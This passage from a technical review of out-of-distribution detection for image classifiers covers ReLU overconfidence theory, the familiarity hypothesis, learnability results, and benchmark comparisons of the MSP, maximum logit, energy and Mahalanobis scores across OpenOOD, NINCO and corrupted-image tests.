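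This second failure comes from the nearest-point rule, not from distances in general. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the squared distances to each class's training points and used the closer class, the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%. Averaging over both classes gave 0%, because the OOD points lie in the middle.

### High confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks behave like the linear classifier in the first dataset once an input is far enough away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has three steps:

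1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
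3. In that last region, each logit equals a slope times α plus a constant. If one class has the largest slope, the gap between its logit and the others grows without limit, and the MSP approaches 1.

The result holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have identical weights on the input in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs, and average and max pooling. It does not cover radial basis function networks, where the influence of each training point fades with distance, so the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

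Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique operating on a ReLU network's output can identify these distant inputs as OOD, but their proof covers only softmax confidence. If a network's two logits were −α and −2α, the MSP would approach 1 as α grew, while the maximum logit and the energy score would fall without limit. The theorem therefore guarantees high sharpness but does not determine the level.

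The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying random noise images by increasing factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, each of four classifiers still assigned confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of the noise images. Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise raised its median factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect.

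The MSP of the normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 85.0% to 87.2% on four sets of real photographs, but only 3.5% on noise that an optimiser had altered to raise the network's confidence. High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is always possible for such a network, but the theorem does not establish how often natural images cause it.

### Confident about the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the failures come from what the scores measure, not only from poor scores. In their view, a logit score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and a feature-based score measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution. They call the approach misspecified, meaning that even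 a perfect answer to the question the classifier was trained on would not answer the user's question.

A network trained to separate cars from trucks needs only features that differ between the two, so it may not learn the features that distinguish dogs from both. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on these two classes from CIFAR-10, its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on trucks. They also trained a larger network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives related evidence that training discards information, describing a particularly severe loss of independent directions in the features of classifiers trained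 on a single domain.

Tests on ImageNet classifiers showed that a classifier can be unsure about an image from the training distribution and confident about one from outside it. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and human annotators had recorded which labels fit each photograph. A classifier has good reason to be unsure about such an image, even though it comes from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the 1,000 the classifiers were trained on, the AUROC was only about 60%.

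The opposite error occurred on the "Striped" class of a textures dataset, where all the logit scores performed about as well as guessing. The classifiers were as confident about the stripes as about familiar images. ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so a network may have learned stripes as evidence for a known class. This one texture class was chosen because it shows the problem, so the result does not measure how common the problem is.

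A broader test used 14 models and three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, the textures dataset, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities. The table shows results for four of the models on two of the datasets. One of these models, DINOv2, is very large and was pretrained on internet-scale image data without labels.

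| Model | ImageNet-OOD: MSP | ImageNet-OOD: maximum logit | Textures: MSP | Textures: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

These error rates are high for an alarm, but well below the 95% expected from guessing. They also depend on the data and the model. Across all 14 models, the maximum logit accepted about 49% of the textures, so the claim that most OOD images pass as familiar does not hold for every dataset.

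Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar data was 96.3%. On SNLI, a similar dataset written from image captions, the FPR95 of the logit scores was 95.0% to 95.7%, no better than guessing. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the FPR95 was 82.6% to 88.4% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

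The SNLI result is a clear failure at shift detection. It is weaker evidence about new-class detection, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. If a model handles SNLI's captions correctly, a full-spectrum evaluation would count accepting them as the right result.

### Why a better density estimate may not help

The objection also applies to the energy score, which Liu and colleagues justified as a measure of how common an image is in the training distribution. The odds at the start of this section depend on the density of OOD data as well, so p(x | ID) alone is not enough to compute them.

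Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of the same width, one for ID data centred on 0 and one for OOD data centred on 2. A perfect model of the ID data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking points by this density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them from left to right gives 92.1%, the best possible result, but choosing that direction requires knowing where the OOD data are.

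The same conflict appeared on image features. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured spread of the features with an equal spread in every direction, which made the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance a worse description of familiar ImageNet images. The AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily as the description got worse.

### Larger models, combined scores and ensembles

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to test whether detection failures come from information missing in the features or from a poor choice of score. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector cannot be. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect even with features from the largest DINOv2 model. Li and colleagues consider this gap irreducible for any detector using those features. The test cannot show that, because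 a more flexible oracle might separate features that a linear one cannot.

The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle on every model, so the features contained useful information that the scores did not use. Li and colleagues closed much of the gap by restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions, which they found using the OOD images. On four ImageNet classifiers, this raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so they could not have been chosen in advance for all three.

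Larger models and broader training data helped. Among 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for the MSP. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes reduces the problem, since the network learns more features that might distinguish a new class. However, several models, including some with the best results, were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the images in ImageNet-OOD.

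Combining scores gave less consistent gains. Li and colleagues added the normalised MSP to the normalised Mahalanobis distance. This helped some models on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If two kinds of image produce the same features, they also produce the same logits, so no combination of feature and logit scores can tell them apart.

Ensembles combine the predictions of several trained networks to estimate uncertainty about the model itself. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates, because fewer models remain plausible, but unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. Li and colleagues tested this with a statistical approximation of the uncertainty in a network's last layer, which learned to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As they added training data, detection got worse and its performance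 approached that of a single fixed network. The experiment supports their reasoning about model uncertainty, but it did not compare full ensembles of separately trained networks.

One remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else, which works when the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class was trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network classified bottles and cans as OOD, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

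*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on different tests, and describes its findings as complementary to this argument. It also found that one benchmark included a training class in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. A score far below chance can therefore come from a mistake in the test, and researchers have to rule this out before blaming the detector.

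### The familiarity hypothesis

A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution can still be useful if it usually tracks that property. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, explain why it often does. A trained network has features that respond to parts and patterns of the known classes. A new object lacks many of these parts and patterns, so it activates fewer features and produces lower logits. On this account, the maximum logit works because it falls when familiar features are absent, so the network does not need to have learned anything about the new object.

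In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about 6. To check that this difference came from the objects and not the backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes of photographs with outlined objects. They then blurred only the object in each picture, which showed which features depended on it.

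They then examined why photographs of seven new classes had lower logits. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that respond when the object is missing and count against the class accounted for another 1.1, and the remaining object-related features for 0.2. Across all 857 photographs of new classes, the first group explained almost all the variation in the score.

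Under the hypothesis, the maximum logit should also do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which weights features whether or not they matter for a class. On five tests with new classes, AUROC ranged from 73.2% to 88.3% for the maximum logit, 71.8% to 87.8% for the MSP and 45.4% to 63.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Dietterich and Guyer also expected that training on additional classes would produce more informative features. In another test, on ten CIFAR-100 classes, training the network on 80 additional classes raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten original logits.

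This account is compatible with the first toy dataset because its OOD points are in an unusual place, beyond a known class, where the logits become more extreme. In the networks Dietterich and Guyer examined, new classes mostly lay near the centre of the feature space, between the known classes, as in the second dataset. Liang and colleagues assume the same arrangement in a theoretical analysis, where OOD features are a noisy mixture of the features of two known classes. They observed that OOD images tend to have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the classes the network did not choose. Both differences lower the MSP. How well a logit score works therefore depends largely on whether new inputs fall between the known classes or beyond them.

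The hypothesis also predicts two kinds of failure. A familiar object that is partly hidden may look new, and a new object beside a familiar one may go unnoticed because the familiar object activates the usual features. Dietterich and Guyer supported the first prediction by blurring the known objects. The AUROC for separating known from new classes was 67.1% with sharp photographs and fell to 54.0%, barely above chance, with the blurred ones.

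A third problem arises when a new class shares many features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the classifier confidently mistakes the new class for the known one. The dogs that looked like cats to Li and colleagues' network fit this description. Dietterich and Guyer also think that reliance on familiar features seems to be an inherent consequence of training without the new classes. They therefore agree with Li and colleagues about much of the mechanism, but disagree about how often it gives a good enough answer.

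### When detection is possible at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study whether any algorithm could detect OOD inputs after seeing only ID data. They call detection learnable if there is one algorithm that, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, approaches the best achievable result as its training set grows. They study this for both classification error and AUROC.

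Without restrictions on the distributions, no algorithm that uses only the training data can always find the best detector. Suppose two systems have the same training data, but OOD inputs fall mostly in region A in the first and mostly in region B in the second. If both regions also contain ID inputs, the best detector gives its lowest scores to A in the first system and to B in the second. The training data can't be used to distinguish the two systems.

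Keeping the ID and OOD inputs completely apart is not enough either. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. It becomes possible under stronger conditions:

- **A minimum distance.** If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from all ID inputs, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it covers more of the ID data as the sample grows.
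- **Smooth densities.** If the ID and OOD data do not overlap, it is enough for either the ID or the OOD density to change gradually, within a known limit.

In both cases, the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution. A fixed number is enough only if the ID data also fit within a region of limited size. The first method is the distance score from the toy datasets with a threshold at τ. In the second toy dataset, the OOD points are closer to the familiar outliers than many ring points are to their neighbours. A threshold small enough to reject the OOD points would therefore also reject many familiar points until the sample became much denser.

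According to Fang and colleagues, detection is learnable for images when the OOD data differ clearly from the ID data in both content and style. Their results for fully connected networks also give theoretical support to work based on the MSP and the energy score, though they conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. Learnability means that a suitable algorithm exists, but ordinary classifier training may not be it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

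## Comparisons across many datasets

Constructed cases show that a score can succeed or fail depending on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, but not how often each happens with real images. Several studies have tried to measure this by changing the datasets while keeping the scores and training procedure fixed.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They tested each network on the other two datasets and on images of faces, objects and scenes from four more. They excluded two pairs of ID and OOD datasets with overlapping classes, leaving 16 pairs.

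Tajwar and colleagues compared the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance and with ODIN, a variant of the MSP. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. For the main comparison, they fixed the temperature at 1,000 and did not change the pixels, so that no OOD data influenced the detector. At such a high temperature, ODIN is the same kind of score as MCM.

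| Number of pairs (of 16) on which | Full training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| the MSP beats ODIN | 2 | 3 |
| the MSP beats the Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 9 |
| ODIN beats the Mahalanobis distance | 4 | 13 |

These counts do not show how large the differences were. With full training data, ODIN beat the MSP on 14 pairs, but by less than one point of AUROC on 12 of them. The MSP won by 6.7 points on the pair of CIFAR-10 and faces. Over all 16 pairs, ODIN averaged 88.5% and the MSP averaged 88.4%.

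Three of the MSP's nine wins over the Mahalanobis distance are also negligible, at 0.1 or 0.2 points, but the other six range from 5 to 15 points. On CIFAR-100 against LSUN scenes, the Mahalanobis distance led the MSP by 86.9% to 82.7% with full training data, but the order reversed with a tenth of the data, where it trailed by 50.9% to 66.1%.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis distance's weaker results with little training data to its covariance matrix, a table of numbers that describes the spread of the features and takes many images to estimate. A simpler distance without this matrix beat the Mahalanobis distance on 10 pairs with little training data but on only 4 with all of it, which supports their explanation. However, the classifiers' accuracy also fell with less data, from 79% to 37% on CIFAR-100, so the covariance matrix may not be the only cause.

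Even with little data, the Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher average AUROC than the MSP (77.6% against 77.2%), because it was far better at separating house numbers from photographs of objects. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC on house numbers was 89.7%, compared with 60.5% for the MSP. The ranking of the two detectors therefore depends on whether one counts the comparisons each wins or averages their AUROCs.

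Tuning can matter more than the choice of detector. When Tajwar and colleagues used the OOD data to pick ODIN's temperature and pixel changes separately for each pair of datasets, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 against house numbers rose from 81.2% to 96.2%. With a tenth of the training data, the tuned ODIN beat the MSP on all 16 pairs. An engineer would not normally have such images in advance, and Zhang and colleagues list this kind of tuning among the errors that make published results too optimistic. The MSP and the maximum logit have no settings to tune, so tuning another method this way gives it an unfair advantage over them.

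Six of the 16 pairs use resized copies of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Zhang and colleagues exclude these copies from their benchmarks because the resizing left artefacts that make detection trivial. With full training data, the Mahalanobis distance outperformed the MSP on all six pairs, but it also did so on 8 of the other 10, so the artefacts do not explain its overall lead.

### Near and far data in OpenOOD v1.5

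OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods on four main benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used one publicly available ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the OOD sets in each group, with the standard deviation across the three training runs.

| ID data | OOD group | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
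|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 91.1 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 ± 0.1 | 81.1 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 ± 0.4 | 79.7 ± 0.6 | 79.8 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 ± 0.1 | 82.9 ± 0.0 | 82.5 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 91.1 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
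| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

On near-OOD data, the three scores are always within one point of one another, and the best one varies. The MSP's lead on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Its lead on ImageNet-200 is well beyond that variation but is still less than one point. The clearest difference is on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, where the maximum logit and the energy score are more than four points ahead of the MSP. This fits the 2019 argument that the MSP performs worse when there are many classes, although the comparison uses only one network.

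The benchmark affects AUROC more than the choice among these three scores does. The MSP's AUROC ranges from 76% to 91% across benchmarks. The labels "near" and "far" don't reliably predict difficulty. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, all three scores did worse on the far group than on the near group.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no detector performs best on every benchmark. Rankings can reverse by large margins between datasets. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, had the highest AUROC on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, at 95.7%. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10 it scored 78.5%, 12 points below the MSP. A detector based on nearest-neighbour distance between features scored higher than the MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 (90.6% against 88.0%) but lower on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K (71.1% against 76.0%).

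The Mahalanobis distance can rank above or below the MSP even in studies that use the same ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Tajwar and colleagues found it three points ahead of the MSP. In OpenOOD v1.5, whose near-OOD group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it scored 84.2%, almost four points behind the MSP. Its standard deviation across training runs there was 2.4 points, ten times the MSP's. The two studies used different networks and training lengths, so their results for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 reflect the training setup as well as the formula.

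OpenOOD also has a public leaderboard, which in 2023 ranked ImageNet-1K entries by near-OOD AUROC. Each entry combined a detector with a particular network. ASH ranked first with 82.2% on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of the training images. The MSP ranked eleventh with 77.5% on the same network. None of the top fifteen entries used the maximum logit or the energy score. A simple score on a well-trained network could therefore outrank more elaborate detectors on other networks.

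The 2024 version of the benchmark paper also shows how much the network matters. It tested the MSP and the maximum logit on three vision transformers of the same size: an ordinary ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2 with a linear classifier trained on its features. The DINOv2 classifier beat the ordinary one in every OOD test. CLIP was clearly better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

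### Adding altered images of known classes

OpenOOD v1.5 also includes full-spectrum tests, which count altered images of known classes as ID. On ImageNet-1K, including these images lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 points. The MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD data. Both tests used the same OOD images and the same network, so the drop comes entirely from altered images that received low scores.

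Rankings also changed. GradNorm, a detector based on the size of a gradient in the last layer, was 3 points behind the MSP in the standard near-OOD test but 2 points ahead in the full-spectrum one. Huang and Li's MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%, and moved from below the MSP to above it.

Zhang and colleagues regard the drop as a fault in current detectors. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% on the ordinary images to 54% on the combined ID set. The network must therefore have misclassified some of the altered images that received low scores. Flagging those images counts as an error in this test, although it would be correct in failure detection.

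### When the OOD images contain known classes

All of these comparisons assume that the OOD images contain no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked this for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?* (2023) by inspecting 400 random images from each commonly used OOD set. They counted an image as ID if an object from any of the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background. By this standard, 59.5% of Places, 57.0% of Species and 53.4% of the easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) were ID.

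Some of the errors come from overlapping class lists. Places includes hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other errors come from individual pictures, such as a photograph of the sky with an aeroplane in it. The "striped" class in the textures dataset often shows zebras, which are also an ImageNet class. This may explain part of the failure that Li and colleagues found on striped images, since a network should be confident when it recognises a zebra.

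Contamination limits the best possible result. Suppose a share c of the images labeled OOD shows known classes, and those images score like any other ID image. A perfect detector accepts 95% of them, so its measured FPR95 is 0.95c. Its AUROC is 1 − c/2, because it ranks those images against ID images no better than chance. For Species, where c is 0.57, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 54% and an AUROC of 71.5%.

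Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose half the images in an OOD test set show known objects in the background. A strong detector accepts 95% of these images and 20% of the true OOD images, so its measured FPR95 is 57.5%. A weaker detector misses many of the background objects, so it accepts only 60% of the contaminated images, but it also accepts 40% of the true OOD images. Its measured FPR95 is 50%, which looks better even though it makes twice as many real errors.

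Bitterwolf and colleagues found signs of this with a vision transformer. Removing images of the known classes lowered FPR95 more for the Mahalanobis distance than for the MSP on each of four contaminated sets. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent false acceptances were images that contained an ImageNet class.

Zhang and colleagues then compared results on the full OOD sets with results on the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had verified. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 on each. The textures row uses a version without four classes that overlap with ImageNet.

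| OOD set | Share found to be ID | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 80.6 → 86.0 | 84.1 → 90.1 | 84.0 → 90.1 |
| Species | 57.0% | 75.2 → 84.4 | 72.8 → 83.9 | 72.0 → 83.1 |
| SSB, hard half | 41.6% | 72.1 → 75.6 | 72.5 → 73.0 | 72.1 → 72.2 |
| Textures | 20.0% | 82.4 → 82.8 | 88.4 → 88.1 | 88.7 → 88.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 84.9 → 84.1 | 89.2 → 88.8 | 89.1 → 88.7 |
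| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 88.4 → 88.8 | 91.2 → 91.4 | 90.6 → 90.7 |

On Places and Species, all three scores had looked 5 to 11 points worse than they were, and Zhang and colleagues left both sets out of their ImageNet benchmark. They kept the hard half of SSB because its full and verified versions gave similar results, even though 41.6% of the images checked there were ID. The similar results suggest that the network scored many of those known objects as low as the truly new classes.

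On that set, the MSP went from slightly behind the maximum logit to 2.7 points ahead. The verified version has only 208 images, so this reversal could be chance. It still shows that the half-point differences in the near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K are weak evidence of which score is better, because this set provides half of that average.

### Results on verified images

To avoid these problems, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It contains 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and they inspected each image themselves. They tested eleven detection methods on a wide range of public ImageNet classifiers, measuring FPR95 and AUROC for each new class and averaging the results. The table shows seven of the classifiers, with "Broad" marking those pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

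| Network | Pre-training | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: maximum logit | FPR95: energy | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: maximum logit | AUROC: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | Broad | 51.9 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 87.2 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| ViT-B-384 | None | 69.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Broad | 47.2 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 64.7 | 71.5 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 76.2 | 64.6 |
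| DeiT3-B-384 | Broad | 61.8 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 74.9 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | None | 67.3 | 72.8 | 87.6 | 81.7 | 76.4 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.2 |

Every row uses the same test images, but the best score varies with the network. On the first network, the energy score accepts 15 percentage points fewer of the OOD images than the MSP does. On ConvNeXt-B without pre-training, it accepts 24 percentage points more, close to the 95% expected from guessing. These differences are much larger than any among the three scores in OpenOOD v1.5, which used a single ResNet-50 for all three scores' ImageNet-1K results. On that kind of network, NINCO also shows almost no difference in AUROC between the scores.

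FPR95 and AUROC can favor different scores for the same network. For DeiT3-B with broad pre-training, the maximum logit has a lower FPR95 than the MSP but also a lower AUROC. It rejects more OOD images at the 95% threshold, but the OOD images it accepts must rank higher among the ID images. The maximum logit had a lower FPR95 than the MSP on 16 of the 26 classifiers but a higher AUROC on only 6. For the energy score, the counts were 11 and 5. Whether a paper recommends the maximum logit or the MSP can therefore depend on which measure it reports.

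Pre-training accounts for much of the pattern in FPR95. The maximum logit beat the MSP on all nine networks whose only pre-training was on ImageNet-21K, but on three of the twelve without pre-training. The networks are public ones with different training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra data.

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that many detectors do not consistently improve on the MSP. The relative Mahalanobis distance was one exception, with a lower FPR95 than the MSP on 22 of the 26 networks. It subtracts a measure of how unusual the image is compared with the training data as a whole from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The ordinary distance gave the best single result, an FPR95 of 27.5% on ViT-B-384 with broad pre-training, but reached 87.4% on another network.

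Averages also hide failures on particular classes. That best combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. For the same network, the maximum logit improved on the MSP mainly for easier classes and only slightly for the hardest ones.

Switching to NINCO changed some rankings. On the older OOD sets, the MSP worked best with CLIP-pretrained vision transformers, but on NINCO it worked best with ConvNeXt-B. NINCO also contains different classes from the older sets, so cleaning alone does not explain this change.

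### Plain and synthetic images

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. A camera fault or a covered lens could produce similar inputs. They counted a detector as failing on a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images.

Some of the best detectors on natural photographs failed these tests, so a good average on photographs doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject an obviously useless input. On ConvNeXt-B without pre-training, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. The MSP accepted none of them, but it accepted 60.5% of the images in another synthetic set. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which was very consistent on NINCO, failed several synthetic tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

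### Mislabelled images inside ImageNet

NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet's in appearance as well as content. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, reduced this difference by finding new classes inside ImageNet's validation set. They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using an AI-generated description, a reverse image search and examples of similar ImageNet classes. A third joined them when they disagreed.

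They confirmed that 655 images showed only objects from outside the class list, covering 522 new classes. Another 962 contained a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. In one of the confirmed images, ImageNet had labeled a fish called a Denison barb as an electric ray.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 post-hoc detectors, including the MSP, maximum logit and energy score, on eight image classifiers. The lowest FPR95, 64.4%, came from a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature vector to the same length, using features from DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. The best detector on ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80.2%. The MSP, maximum logit and energy score therefore each accepted at least 64.4% of the new-class images on every classifier, and at least 80.2% on ResNet-50.

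The same classifiers do much better on other test sets. For EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, the lowest FPR95 that any detector reached was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Across these and twelve other OOD sets, seven detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one set. The MSP and the maximum logit were not among them, and the energy score was best on only one set, in a modified form that caps unusually large activations.

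With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on an FPR95 is just under 4 points. The difference between DINOv3 (64.4%) and EVA02-L (65.0%) is well within that margin, but the differences from ResNet-50 and from NINCO exceed it.

The error rate is high because of how the images were selected. Each one had already misled the people who built ImageNet, and more than half show something closely related to the labelled class, such as a different breed or a near-identical instrument. ImageNet's training images were labelled in a similar way, so the classifiers may also have learned from some of the same mistakes. The FPR95 of 65% therefore measures performance on especially confusing objects, and a deployed classifier would probably encounter less confusing ones on average.

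Tests with vision-language models give some evidence about what the detectors lacked. Two SigLIP models had the best result, 71.8%, when only the scores for the 1,000 known class names were used. Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave NegLabel different lists of extra words. For SigLIP2, words from WordNet gave an FPR95 of 68.9%, while names of close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model, gave 51.3%. With the correct names of all 522 new classes, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. A real detector would not have that list, but the result shows that the model's features could distinguish most of these objects from the known classes when the correct names were available for comparison.

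## Tests on corrupted images

Corruption benchmarks contain no new classes, so comparing their images with clean ones tests whether a score detects distribution shift. Published results range from near chance to almost perfect. The maximum softmax probability barely changes when a CIFAR-10 image is brightened, but it separates most clean ImageNet photographs from heavily blurred ones.

### The effect of severity

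*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train networks that estimate their own uncertainty. It reports detection results at each of CIFAR-10-C's five severities, averaged over 19 kinds of corruption. One baseline is an ordinary classifier, with figures taken from an earlier paper by Yoon and Kim. The score is one minus the probability of the top class, which reverses the MSP's ranking and so separates the images as well as the MSP does.

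| Training method | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Evidential deep learning | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| Ni and colleagues' method | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

These figures are AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. At any threshold, recall is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted images that are ID. AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall. In the ten example scores used earlier to explain AUROC, the ID images score 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the OOD images score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Precision is 100% at thresholds of 10, 9 and 8. Lowering the threshold to 6 admits one OOD image, so precision falls to 4/5, or 80%. At a threshold of 3 it is 5/8, or 62.5%. The average precision over the five ID images is (100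 + 100 + 100 + 80 + 62.5) / 5 = 88.5%.

Chance is always 50% for AUROC, but for AUPR it depends on the sizes of the two groups. If the scores are random, the accepted images contain the same share of ID images as the whole test, at every threshold. Ni and colleagues treat clean images as the positive class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10-C contains a damaged copy of each one for every corruption and severity. When all the clean images are compared with all the copies for one corruption at one severity, chance for AUPR is 10,000 / 20,000, or 50%.

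The MSP is only 6.4 points better than guessing at severity 1, but 25 points better at severity 5, which is half the distance from chance to a perfect result. Each step in severity adds between 4 and 5.5 points. The training method matters less than the severity in this comparison. The best and worst of the three methods differ by 9.5 points at severity 5, while the ordinary classifier gains 18.6 points between severity 1 and severity 5.

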